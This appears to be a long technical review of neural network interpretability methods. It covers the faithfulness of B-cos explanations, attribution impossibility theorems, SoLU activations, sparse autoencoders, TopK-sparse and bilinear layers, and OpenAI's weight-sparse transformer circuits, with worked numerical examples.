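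The distinction matters most when a score looks wrong. Wang and colleagues show a HateXplain text that both the annotators and the model considered not toxic, in which the B-cos explanation marks a racial slur as evidence for "not toxic". They say such explanations can reveal spurious correlations the model has learned, but "may occasionally misattribute" a token's contribution. Misattribution would be impossible if the equation alone made scores faithful. Deleting the slur and running the model again would help to show which happened here. If the model's confidence in "not toxic" fell, it had probably treated the word as harmless in that context, but if its confidence rose, the score was misleading about the word's effect.

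### The unexplained attention weights

In transformers, the explanation also takes the attention weights as given. The dynamic linear map includes these weights but not the comparisons between tokens that produced them. It therefore shows how much each token contributed, but not why the model attended to it.

Suppose a layer processes the phrase "dull but good", and its learned matrix V turns "good" into 2, "dull" into −2 and "but" into 0. The word "but" signals that the second adjective matters more, so the attention weights are 0.7 on "good", 0.1 on "dull" and 0.2 on "but":

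0.7 · 2 + 0.1 · (−2) + 0.2 · 0 = 1.2

The contribution of "but" is 0. If the phrase were "dull and good", the layer might give each adjective a weight of 0.4, and the output would be 0. A map of this layer would not highlight "but", even though the conjunction determined the result.

This example has only one layer. In a full transformer, earlier layers can copy information about "but" into the other tokens, so the word can receive a score that way. A developer could also investigate the attention weights separately. Böhle and colleagues point out that every neuron inside a B-cos network has its own row, and the same method could trace the numbers that enter the comparisons back to the input. But each comparison multiplies numbers from two tokens, so a full account would need scores for pairs of tokens, and the usual explanation has only one score per word.

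Letting the attention weights vary is not an easy remedy either. The gradient lets them vary, but on B-cos BERT it had lower comprehensiveness than W(x), which freezes them. Freezing the weights ignores how they change with the input, but it ranked the words better in this test.

### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Whether each of these shortcomings counts against faithfulness depends on how one defines faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in the literature, but they traced the existing tests to three assumptions, each with different consequences for B-cos.

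Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that behave identically. LIME and Shapley methods give such models the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, because they use only a model's outputs. W(x) may differ between them, because it depends on the steps inside the network, and different steps can produce the same outputs. Someone who wants to know what happens inside a network could fairly reject the assumption, on the grounds that two networks with different internal steps ought to have different explanations.

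Under the same assumption, an explanation must produce the same decision as the model. W(x) always does so for the input it was computed from, but it can fail for other inputs, as the earlier three-neuron example showed. A developer therefore cannot use one matrix as a simplified copy of the network.

The prediction assumption requires similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Researchers test it by changing the input slightly and checking whether the explanation stays similar. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this is difficult with text because words are discrete. The pointing games and deletion tests used for B-cos do not measure this stability.

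Heat maps and deletion tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, depend on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse this assumption. The neuron with weight vector (1, 0) violates it because its second input changes how much the first one contributes.

This makes the deletion results for B-cos more informative. The equation doesn't show how the model's output changes when words are removed from a text, so a good score in a deletion test is additional evidence. The pointing games are weaker evidence by Jacovi and Goldberg's standards. They advise against using correct labels to judge faithfulness, because labels reflect human ideas of what the model should have done, and because an explanation method should work equally well for wrong predictions. Both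 pointing games use labels to define the right location and leave out inputs that the model misclassifies.

### Comparing explanations on the same model

B-cos explanations do well in deletion tests, but the main comparison for language models is between B-cos explanations of one model and post-hoc explanations of another. The scores can therefore reflect differences between the models as well as between the explanation methods. Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's confidence falls when the tokens ranked most important are deleted, so a model that loses confidence easily can get a high score with a mediocre explanation.

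The first version of the paper by Wang and colleagues helps separate the effects because it also reports post-hoc explanations of B-cos BERT itself. The later version replaced these results with the comparison to Saloss BERT. The next table gives the scores for B-cos and its three strongest competitors, all on B-cos BERT with B = 1.5. The IMDB figures differ from those in the later version, which come from a model with B = 1.25.

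| Dataset and measure | B-cos | LIME | Gradient times input | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 64.22 | 57.99 | 26.89 | 15.90 |
| AG News, sufficiency (lower is better) | −1.26 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 3.91 |
| AG News, sequence pointing game (higher is better) | 87.92 | 79.30 | 48.24 | 52.71 |
| IMDB, comprehensiveness | 75.33 | 70.05 | 61.74 | 35.95 |
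| IMDB, sufficiency | −2.95 | −1.55 | −2.39 | 0.66 |
| IMDB, sequence pointing game | 70.27 | 60.03 | 52.95 | 52.14 |
| HateXplain, comprehensiveness | 59.66 | 40.84 | 44.93 | 39.60 |
| HateXplain, sufficiency | −4.89 | 3.84 | −0.60 | 0.66 |
| HateXplain, sequence pointing game | 77.57 | 59.14 | 53.57 | 65.02 |

The B-cos explanation ranks first in all nine rows, so its advantage does not depend on the change of model. Its lead is smaller, however, averaging 8.7 points in comprehensiveness over the best competitor on B-cos BERT, compared with 14.6 when the competitors explain conventional BERT. LIME comes closest in five of the nine rows and is only about five points behind in comprehensiveness on IMDB.

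The same explanation method can score very differently on different models. LIME's comprehensiveness is 13 to 19 points higher on B-cos BERT than on conventional BERT, depending on the dataset. Attention weights, a crude explanation that is the same for every class, gain 6 to 12 points. Shapley value sampling instead drops from 43.96 to 15.90 on AG News. Wang and colleagues used only 25 samples for this method, compared with 3,000 for LIME. The small number may make the Shapley scores noisy, but it cannot by itself explain the drop, because the method did much better on conventional BERT with the same setting.

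The paper reports no scores for DecompX on B-cos BERT, although DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness of any post-hoc method on conventional BERT for AG News. When the methods were all applied to B-cos DistilBERT, the B-cos explanation again scored best on every measurement. Its narrowest lead was in sufficiency on IMDB, where it scored −2.57 and Shapley value sampling scored −2.42.

For images, Böhle and colleagues compared methods on the same B-cos networks from the start, and W(x) scored well above the others in the grid pointing game. These experiments support the conclusion that W(x) explains B-cos models better than the other methods tested on them. They do not establish that its scores predict the effect of removing each part, because deletion tests remove words in groups, and a method can do well on them just by ranking the words well.

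### Impossibility theorems for attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many attribution methods cannot reliably answer questions about the effect of removing or changing input features. Their user sees only the attribution scores for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether a higher credit score would make it more or less likely to approve a loan.

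Specificity here is the lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis across all models for which it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it across all models for which the second is true. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%. Under the theorem's conditions, using the scores is not guaranteed to do better than this kind of guessing.

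The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores always add up to f(x) minus the average output on a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs such as a black image or the training data.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input number, each number gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley method SHAP have both properties. Their scores depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline as well as near x. In a sufficiently flexible class of models, changing the function farther from x can change the scores while leaving the behaviour near x the same. Two models can therefore have identical scores at x but respond in opposite ways to a small change in x.

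B-cos explanations meet these conditions only in part. A B-cos network without biases outputs 0 for an input of all zeros, so its scores add up to f(x) − f(0), as completeness requires for that baseline. Completeness must hold for every baseline, however, and W(x) is computed without one. An input of all zeros is also not a valid image under the six-channel encoding, where the values of each pixel add up to 3. In vision transformers with position embeddings, the scores do not add up to the required total for any baseline, because part of the logit comes from the position embeddings.

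Linearity holds when the whole network is a fixed linear map, as it is when B = 1 and there is no other nonlinearity. With a higher B, the construction does not guarantee it. The definitions also assume that the scores depend only on the function a model computes, but W(x) also depends on the model's internal steps.

The remaining conditions concern the inputs and the models. The input numbers must be able to vary around x, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes under study. Pixels and word embeddings can satisfy this. The models must be able to continue any local behaviour of interest in many different piecewise linear ways. Bilodeau and colleagues note that ReLU networks can naturally do this. B-cos networks with B above 1 generally compute curved functions, so the result would need a separate proof for them.

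The theorem therefore does not apply directly to B-cos explanations, but readers can still make two of the mistakes that Bilodeau and colleagues warn against, even with a single B-cos neuron. The first is to assume that a number with a score of 0 does not affect the output, which the earlier example with input (3, 4) showed to be false. The second is to assume that raising a number with a positive score will raise the output. With B = 2, the weight vector (0.28, 0.96) and the input (4, 3), the output is 3.2, and the first number contributes about 0.9 of it. Raising that number from 4 to 5 lowers the output to about 3.14, because the input turns away from the weight vector.

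Bilodeau and colleagues say that users need additional structure in the model or the data to do better than guessing. Alignment could provide some of this structure, since W(x) approaches the gradient as the cosines approach 1, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes to the input. A guarantee for a trained network would have to specify how closely the network's weights align with its inputs and how large an input change the guarantee covers. The argument from alignment pressure doesn't establish either of these.

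*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of collinear features, which rise and fall together as neighbouring pixels often do, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which is that different models fit the data about equally well. Two B-cos networks with the same accuracy could rely on different pixels of the same object, and each map could be faithful to its own network. Even a faithful map from one network would then be poor evidence about which pixels matter in general.

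To learn how a model's output changes when its input changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They found that this simple approach can outperform more complex attribution methods. To find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark, for example, a developer would alter the watermark in many images and record the outputs. The FunnyBirds benchmark applies the same principle by redrawing a bird without its beak. A developer can still use a B-cos map to choose which parts of the image to alter first.

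## Can a different activation function make neurons readable?

A different activation function can make more neurons readable, though Anthropic's attempt also seems to have hidden part of what the network computes. In June 2022 the company's researchers presented the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, and tested it in language models with up to 50 billion parameters. In all but the largest, the share of neurons that people could quickly explain rose from about 35% to 60%, with almost no change in performance. SoLU is meant to give single neurons a recognisable meaning, whereas B-cos explanations score the words of the input.

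### How SoLU works

Activation functions affect readability because they make single neurons different from other directions in a layer. If a layer were linear, developers could rotate its coordinates and reverse the rotation in the next layer without changing the network's output, so no direction would be special. An activation function removes this freedom because it acts along particular directions, usually those of single neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this account with experiments in which the activation function acted along other directions and the networks' representations lined up with those instead.

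Elhage and colleagues wanted a function that would push concepts onto single neurons more strongly. They started from GELU, which is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x), and replaced the sigmoid with softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The sigmoid depends on one neuron's value, whereas softmax depends on all the neurons in the layer. It raises e to the power of each value and divides the result by the sum of these exponentials, which gives every neuron a share between 0 and 1. SoLU multiplies each value by its share. For four neurons with the values (4, 1, 1, 1), the calculation is:

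exponentials: 54.6, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7, with a sum of about 62.8

shares: 0.870, 0.043, 0.043, 0.043

output: (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04)

The first neuron keeps most of its value, while the others lose nearly all of theirs. Its value goes from four times each of the others to 80 times. If the values are equal, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is a quarter and the output is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

This should encourage a network to give important concepts their own neurons instead of spreading each one over many. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. A concept stored on one of them might produce the vector (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a concept spread over four might produce (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both vectors have a length of 4. After SoLU, the first has a length of 3.55 and the second has a length of 0.88.

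Two concepts that share a neuron also interfere with each other more than before when they occur together. In a layer of four neurons where the other three values are 0, a concept that contributes 1 to a neuron produces an output of 0.48. Two such concepts together produce 1.42, well above 0.95, the sum of their separate outputs, so the next layer receives a distorted signal.

### Recovering the lost performance

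The first models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalisation after SoLU, hoping to keep the activations at a suitable scale and make training easier, and this removed the performance loss.

The researchers compared models with SoLU and the extra normalisation with ordinary ones at sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Every SoLU model performed about as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the largest matched one 1.01 times its size. Results on seven sets of test questions were similar overall, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The changes slowed training by less than 1%. The researchers had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison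 may slightly understate how well it can perform.

### The blinded test

To test whether the neurons had become more readable, three raters, all authors of the paper, examined neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They saw 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each size, in random order and without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages in which it was highly active, with the activations highlighted. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule, such as "phrases about music", that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

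In the models with up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons. The gap was similar at each of these sizes and, with 240 neurons of each kind, is very unlikely to be due to chance. One rater seems to have applied a stricter standard and accepted only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

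In the 64-layer model, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people cannot recognise in two minutes. They also consider it possible that SoLU works less well in very deep networks.

The raters also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU. Its share of readable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU may account for only about half of the improvement.

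Some of the readable neurons showed that early and late layers play different roles. Neurons in early layers often combined tokens into words or registered a token's context. Three separate neurons, for example, responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them responded to the English word. Neurons in late layers helped spell words out token by token. One responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, as in "stragglers". In a one-layer model, the researchers could check such interpretations against the weights. For example, the weights showed that a neuron that responded to base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits, also raised the probability of more base64 tokens.

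The test's raters saw only passages that activated a neuron strongly, so a neuron could pass by responding to one concept at high activations even if it responded to several unrelated ones at low activations. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that neurons with a single meaning at high activations would usually have a single meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to have readable high activations, such as SoLU models, and after publication they came to see the test's weakness as more serious.

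### What the extra normalisation may hide

Low activations matter in SoLU models because of the extra normalisation. It gives every token's list of activations the same length (leaving aside the learned scaling that usually follows). The two ways of storing a concept in a layer of eight neurons then end up equally strong:

| Length of the signal | Concept on one neuron | Concept spread over four neurons |
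|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| After SoLU | 3.55 | 0.88 |
| After normalisation | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The normalisation also cancels the sum in the softmax denominator, because that sum is the same for every neuron in the layer. The next layer therefore receives the same input as if each neuron had computed x · e^x on its own before the normalisation. The exponential still amplifies large values relative to small ones, but dividing by the sum changes only the activations that researchers inspect before the normalisation.

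Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU models therefore give some concepts their own neurons and keep others in superposition. Concepts with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present. When none is present, the normalisation amplifies the weak, spread-out signals of concepts in superposition, so these can still influence the output. One of the researchers tested this on a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The test was not blinded and covered only one neuron, but the researchers thought the effect too striking to be an artefact.

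SoLU may thus have made some concepts easier to read and others harder to find than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation might think they understood the whole layer. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them interpret neurons in early layers where they had previously made almost no progress.

They also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis, since performance returned once the network could superpose concepts again. But normalisation often makes training easier for other reasons, as the researchers expected when they added it, so either effect could explain the recovery. Later research has not settled whether readable neurons reduce performance. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, cites one study in which models improved as their neurons became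 less specialised and another that found a positive correlation between specialised neurons and a model's capacity.

In a test on small image networks, the effect of SoLU on accuracy depended heavily on the rest of the architecture. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, added SoLU and a layer normalisation to the end of each block of layers. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks built from MobileNetV2 and V3 blocks, which are designed for phones and similar devices, but by about 1% in networks built from ConvNeXt blocks. Hollard and colleagues conclude that the MobileNet designs depend on interference between concepts. However, replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation in a MobileNet-type block reduced the fall to 17%, so much of the damage came from combining SoLU with batch normalisation.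 Hollard and colleagues measured accuracy and the angles between activations, but did not test whether people could read the neurons.

### Anthropic's move to dictionary learning

SoLU did not become a standard component. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU transformers as uncommon. It cites a 2023 method that used them to draw graphs of the token sequences that activate each neuron, but the method failed on more complex neurons in later layers.

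Anthropic's researchers later tried stronger restrictions, including training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). This rules out superposition, which needs several active neurons to represent a concept. Yet many of the neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

They explain the result with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The training text contains four equally common patterns, A, B, C and D, and a different token follows each. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens in the other cases. Its average loss, by the usual measure for language models, is

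¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens:

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, so training favours it. Under squared error, both arrangements would have a loss of 0.5 and training would favour neither, but developers do not train language models on squared error. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes in architecture could not produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning.

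However, the example depends on having too few neurons. With three neurons, the model could assign one each to A, B and C, leave all of them off for D, and predict every token correctly. Real language may have far more useful patterns than a model could practically have neurons, but the example does not show how quickly the problem fades as a layer gets wider.

Anthropic turned instead to dictionary learning, which leaves the language model as it is and looks for concepts in its activations afterwards. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, to describe the activations of a one-layer transformer:

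activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that should correspond to one concept, each f is the concept's strength for the current token, and b is a constant. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero. The autoencoder can use squared error because it only has to reproduce the activations, so it avoids the problem in the one-neuron example. The transformer's MLP layer had 512 neurons, from which the researchers extracted between 512 and 131,072 concepts, and they focused on a set of 4,096. In 2024, Anthropic applied the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) is a later edition of the report on that work.

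A sparse autoencoder only approximates the original activations, so replacing them with its output can reduce performance. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) avoid this error in trained image models by dividing a neuron's incoming weights among several new neurons, whose activations always add up to the original activation. The network's output therefore stays the same. The method chooses the division by grouping inputs that contribute to the neuron in similar ways. As with B-cos scores, a correct total does not guarantee a meaningful division, so Bağcı and colleagues also measure how coherent the new neurons are.

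### Keeping only eight neurons active

Later work gives some support to the idea that a wider layer can make up for the shortage of neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons. After ReLU, a step called TopK keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A later normalisation can enlarge the small activations that SoLU shrinks, but it cannot recover those that TopK has removed.

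For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote a description based on the texts that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to judge whether each of 20 new texts activated the neuron, as half of them did. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The Anthropic raters, by contrast, did not systematically see texts that left the neuron inactive.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Score |
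|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest width tested | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone raised the score by 0.1, and TopK added another 0.2. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary model with the same loss. A formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models indicates that cutting the number of active neurons by a further factor of eight, from 64 to eight, requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant.

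Small groups of neurons could also account for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. With only 11 neurons left on, it kept 95% of that probability. Turning off only those 11 reduced the probability to a fifth of its original value, so other neurons could partly replace them. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the typical number was 12.

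Because this model's neurons are mostly readable, Korznikov and colleagues could use them to check dictionary learning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's output and compared the directions it found with those the neurons write to. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input. This suggests that a sparse autoencoder may find different units from those the network uses, even where a readable set exists. All these results come from five-layer models trained on children's stories, so they weaken Anthropic's conclusion but don't show that the method would work in a large general model.

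### Bilinear layers

Bilinear layers make the calculation itself easier to analyse, whether or not the neurons have clear meanings. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, proposed them for this purpose in 2023. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, a paper of which Sharkey is a co-author, developed the analysis. Many current language models use gated layers, in which each neuron computes two dot products, applies an activation function to one and multiplies the results. A bilinear layer leaves the activation function out:

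neuron output = (w · x)(v · x)

Here w and v are two lists of weights. The output is a sum of terms that each multiply two input numbers by a fixed weight, so researchers can write the weights as a table of how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. A standard technique, eigendecomposition, then rewrites any output of the layer as

output = λ₁(p₁ · x)² + λ₂(p₂ · x)² + …

Each p is a pattern in the input, and each λ measures how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. The patterns are at right angles to one another and do not interact. Unlike the matrix W(x) of a B-cos network, they are the same for every input, and researchers can calculate them without running the network on any data.

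Suppose a neuron multiplies a signal a for the word "not" by a signal b for an expected negative word. The product can be written as ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)², with these results:

| "Not" (a) | Negative word expected (b) | ¼(a + b)² | ¼(a − b)² | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One signal alone activates both patterns equally, so they cancel. Both signals together activate only the positive pattern. Pearce and colleagues found a calculation much like this in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. It makes positive words such as "good" more likely when a negation such as "not" appears where the model would otherwise favour negative words. An approximation using one strong positive pattern and one strong negative pattern reproduced much of this behaviour, and its correlation with the actual activation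 was 0.66. Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, so it may not be typical.

In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the strongest patterns looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and a handful of them preserved almost all of the accuracy. The patterns also exposed a fault in networks trained without added noise, which gave weight to isolated pixels at the edge of the image that happened to be useful in the training data.

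Deeper language models are harder to analyse because researchers first have to decide which outputs to decompose. Pearce and colleagues chose concepts from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis again depended on data and the quality of the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation between these concepts and their two-pattern approximations from 0.17 to 0.59, although the usual measures of its quality barely changed. There is also no guarantee that a pattern will correspond to one concept.

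Models with bilinear layers have performed nearly as well as those with other gated layers in the tests so far. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear, ReGLU and SwiGLU versions of a model with about 30 million parameters. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated layers that keep an activation function, and SwiGLU is common in current models. Lower loss is better.

| Training | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
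| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same amount of time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to match the bilinear model's loss, but the bilinear layers ran faster, so training took about as long with either. More efficient software for SwiGLU could change that. The researchers also converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the activation function from its gated layers. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy with the same training, and the gap was still shrinking.

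Researchers have since extended the idea to attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers that replace softmax in the attention layers with the product of two simpler attention patterns, and uses this structure to measure how similar two networks are from their weights. The forum post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that such models, with 500 million parameters, needed about 4% more data than ordinary ones to reach the same loss, though its author says the difference could range from 15% worse to 10% better. The area is still small, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability, including the one by Pearce and colleagues.

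*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) builds each neuron as a logical combination of two signals, either "A and B" or "A and not B". The rule that combines the signals is therefore known in advance, but most of the signals remain polysemantic, and people could read only a small subset of them directly.

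## What do weight-sparse transformers make readable?

Weight-sparse transformers let researchers trace, one connection at a time, how a small language model performs some simple tasks. Gao and colleagues trained such models on Python code. The circuits they found for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Follow-up work in 2026 supports the idea that sparse weights are easier to interpret, but also shows that the usual way of isolating a circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use.

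SoLU and TopK limit how many neurons are strongly active at once, whereas weight sparsity limits how many connections each neuron has. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the OpenAI team explains that removing connections is appealing because, when nearly all weights are exactly zero, unrelated concepts can't interfere with one another through small leftover weights. The same researcher considers having to train a new model a downside, but the team accepted it because the resulting circuits were so clean.

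### Training with almost no weights

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. They were trained on Python code that OpenAI's GPT-4 models generated, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

Each training step starts in the usual way, with a small change to every weight. The software then keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix had six weights and could keep two, a step might look like this:

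after the update: (0.80, −0.03, 0.02, −0.65, 0.01, 0.04)

after zeroing: (0.80, 0, 0, −0.65, 0, 0)

A weight at zero still receives an update in the next step, and it stays nonzero if its new value is among the largest. Training can therefore change which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

All the model's weights can be nonzero at the start, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The limit also covers biases and token embeddings. The software leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that fewer neurons stop working.

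Gao and colleagues also limited the activations, but only mildly. Wherever a layer reads, computes or writes numbers, the largest quarter keep their values and the rest become zero. Stronger limits worsened the trade-off between performance and readability. One component, a table of how often each token follows another, stays dense. People can read this table directly, and the sparse weights don't have to store the same frequencies.

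The shortage of connections should discourage superposition. If a concept were spread over 100 channels, a neuron would need up to 100 weights to read it fully, and a sparse model has few. Reading a concept stored in one or two channels needs far fewer weights. Gao and colleagues start from a version of the superposition hypothesis in which an ordinary network approximates a much larger network with few connections. Korznikov and colleagues deliberately produced such a compression by training an ordinary dense layer to imitate a layer of their sparse model. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons. This shows that compression can cause superposition, but not that ordinary training produces it in the same way.

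### Twenty choices between two tokens

To find circuits, the researchers needed behaviours simple enough to define exactly. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model sees some Python code and has to choose between two continuations. These are five of them:

| What the model has to track | Possible continuations |
|---|---|
| Whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark | The matching closing mark |
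| Whether a list is flat or nested | One closing bracket or two |
| Whether a variable holds a set or a string | ".add" or "+=" |
| Whether a loop began with "for" or "while" | "in" or a colon |
| Whether a line began with "while" or "return" before "True" | A colon or a new line |

The examples come in pairs that differ as little as possible. In the quotation mark task, only the opening mark differs, so a model must use that mark to choose correctly.

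### Cutting a model down to a circuit

The next step is pruning, which removes as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance on one task. The nodes of the resulting circuit are very small. They include neurons, channels inside attention layers, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to another therefore counts as three nodes, joined by two edges (nonzero weights).

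Each node gets a switch that determines whether it stays in the circuit. The software adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + k · number of nodes kept

where k sets how heavily each extra node counts. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in its setting usually changes nothing. The software therefore substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it calculates the updates. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit reaches a chosen loss, normally 0.15. A circuit with this loss on every example gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

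Switching off a node means fixing its activation at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. If a neuron's average is 0.3 and it would reach 2.0 on a particular piece of code, the pruned model uses 0.3. The neuron can no longer carry information about that code, but later layers still receive a typical value from it.

Pruning depends heavily on its settings. For each model and task, the researchers ran it 256 times while a program searched for better settings. They also rescaled the pruned model's final logits because its probabilities were often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this rescaling is justified in general.

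### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by counting the edges in each task's circuit and taking the geometric mean across tasks. Circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, so a single large circuit affects the result less than it would in an ordinary average. Their figure of 16 comes from comparing a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the training data. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at every level of task performance they tested.

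The researchers also ran the reverse test, freezing only the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model running. Performance on the task fell sharply. Together, the two tests show that the circuit was enough to do the task on its own and that the full model needed it to perform well.

At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because the weights have more possible positions and each neuron has fewer of them. For example, spreading 10,000 nonzero weights over 2,000 neurons instead of 1,000 gives each neuron five connections instead of ten.

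Longer training, by contrast, improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a challenge.

Circuit size is only a proxy for what people can understand. Gao and colleagues therefore examined three circuits by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple, removed nodes that pruning had missed, and changed individual activations to check their interpretations.

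### How the model closes a string

In the string-closing task, the opening token combines a round bracket with a quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it solves the task almost perfectly. It uses two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head (one of the parallel calculations in an attention layer).

One neuron writes a positive number to a channel for either kind of quotation mark. The other writes to a second channel, where the number is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark.

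Where the string should end, the attention head calculates a query and multiplies it by the key for each earlier token. Softmax turns the results into attention weights, which the head uses to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' values. The keys come from the first channel and the values from the second.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 for the opening token and 0 for nine other tokens, and the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else:

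attention weight on the opening token: e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) ≈ 0.94

output for a double mark: 0.94 · 1 = 0.94

output for a single mark: 0.94 · (−1) = −0.94

A positive output makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative output makes it use a single one.

In this account, the query has the same positive value at the end of every string, so it carries no information about the code. The researchers checked this by fixing the query at a constant over all the training data. The loss per token rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant reproduces more than four fifths of the query's effect on the loss, even outside the task.

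The four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers think that, with so few connections, someone could have found this mechanism by reading the weights, without choosing a task first. But some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so even here a label such as "quote detector" may be incomplete.

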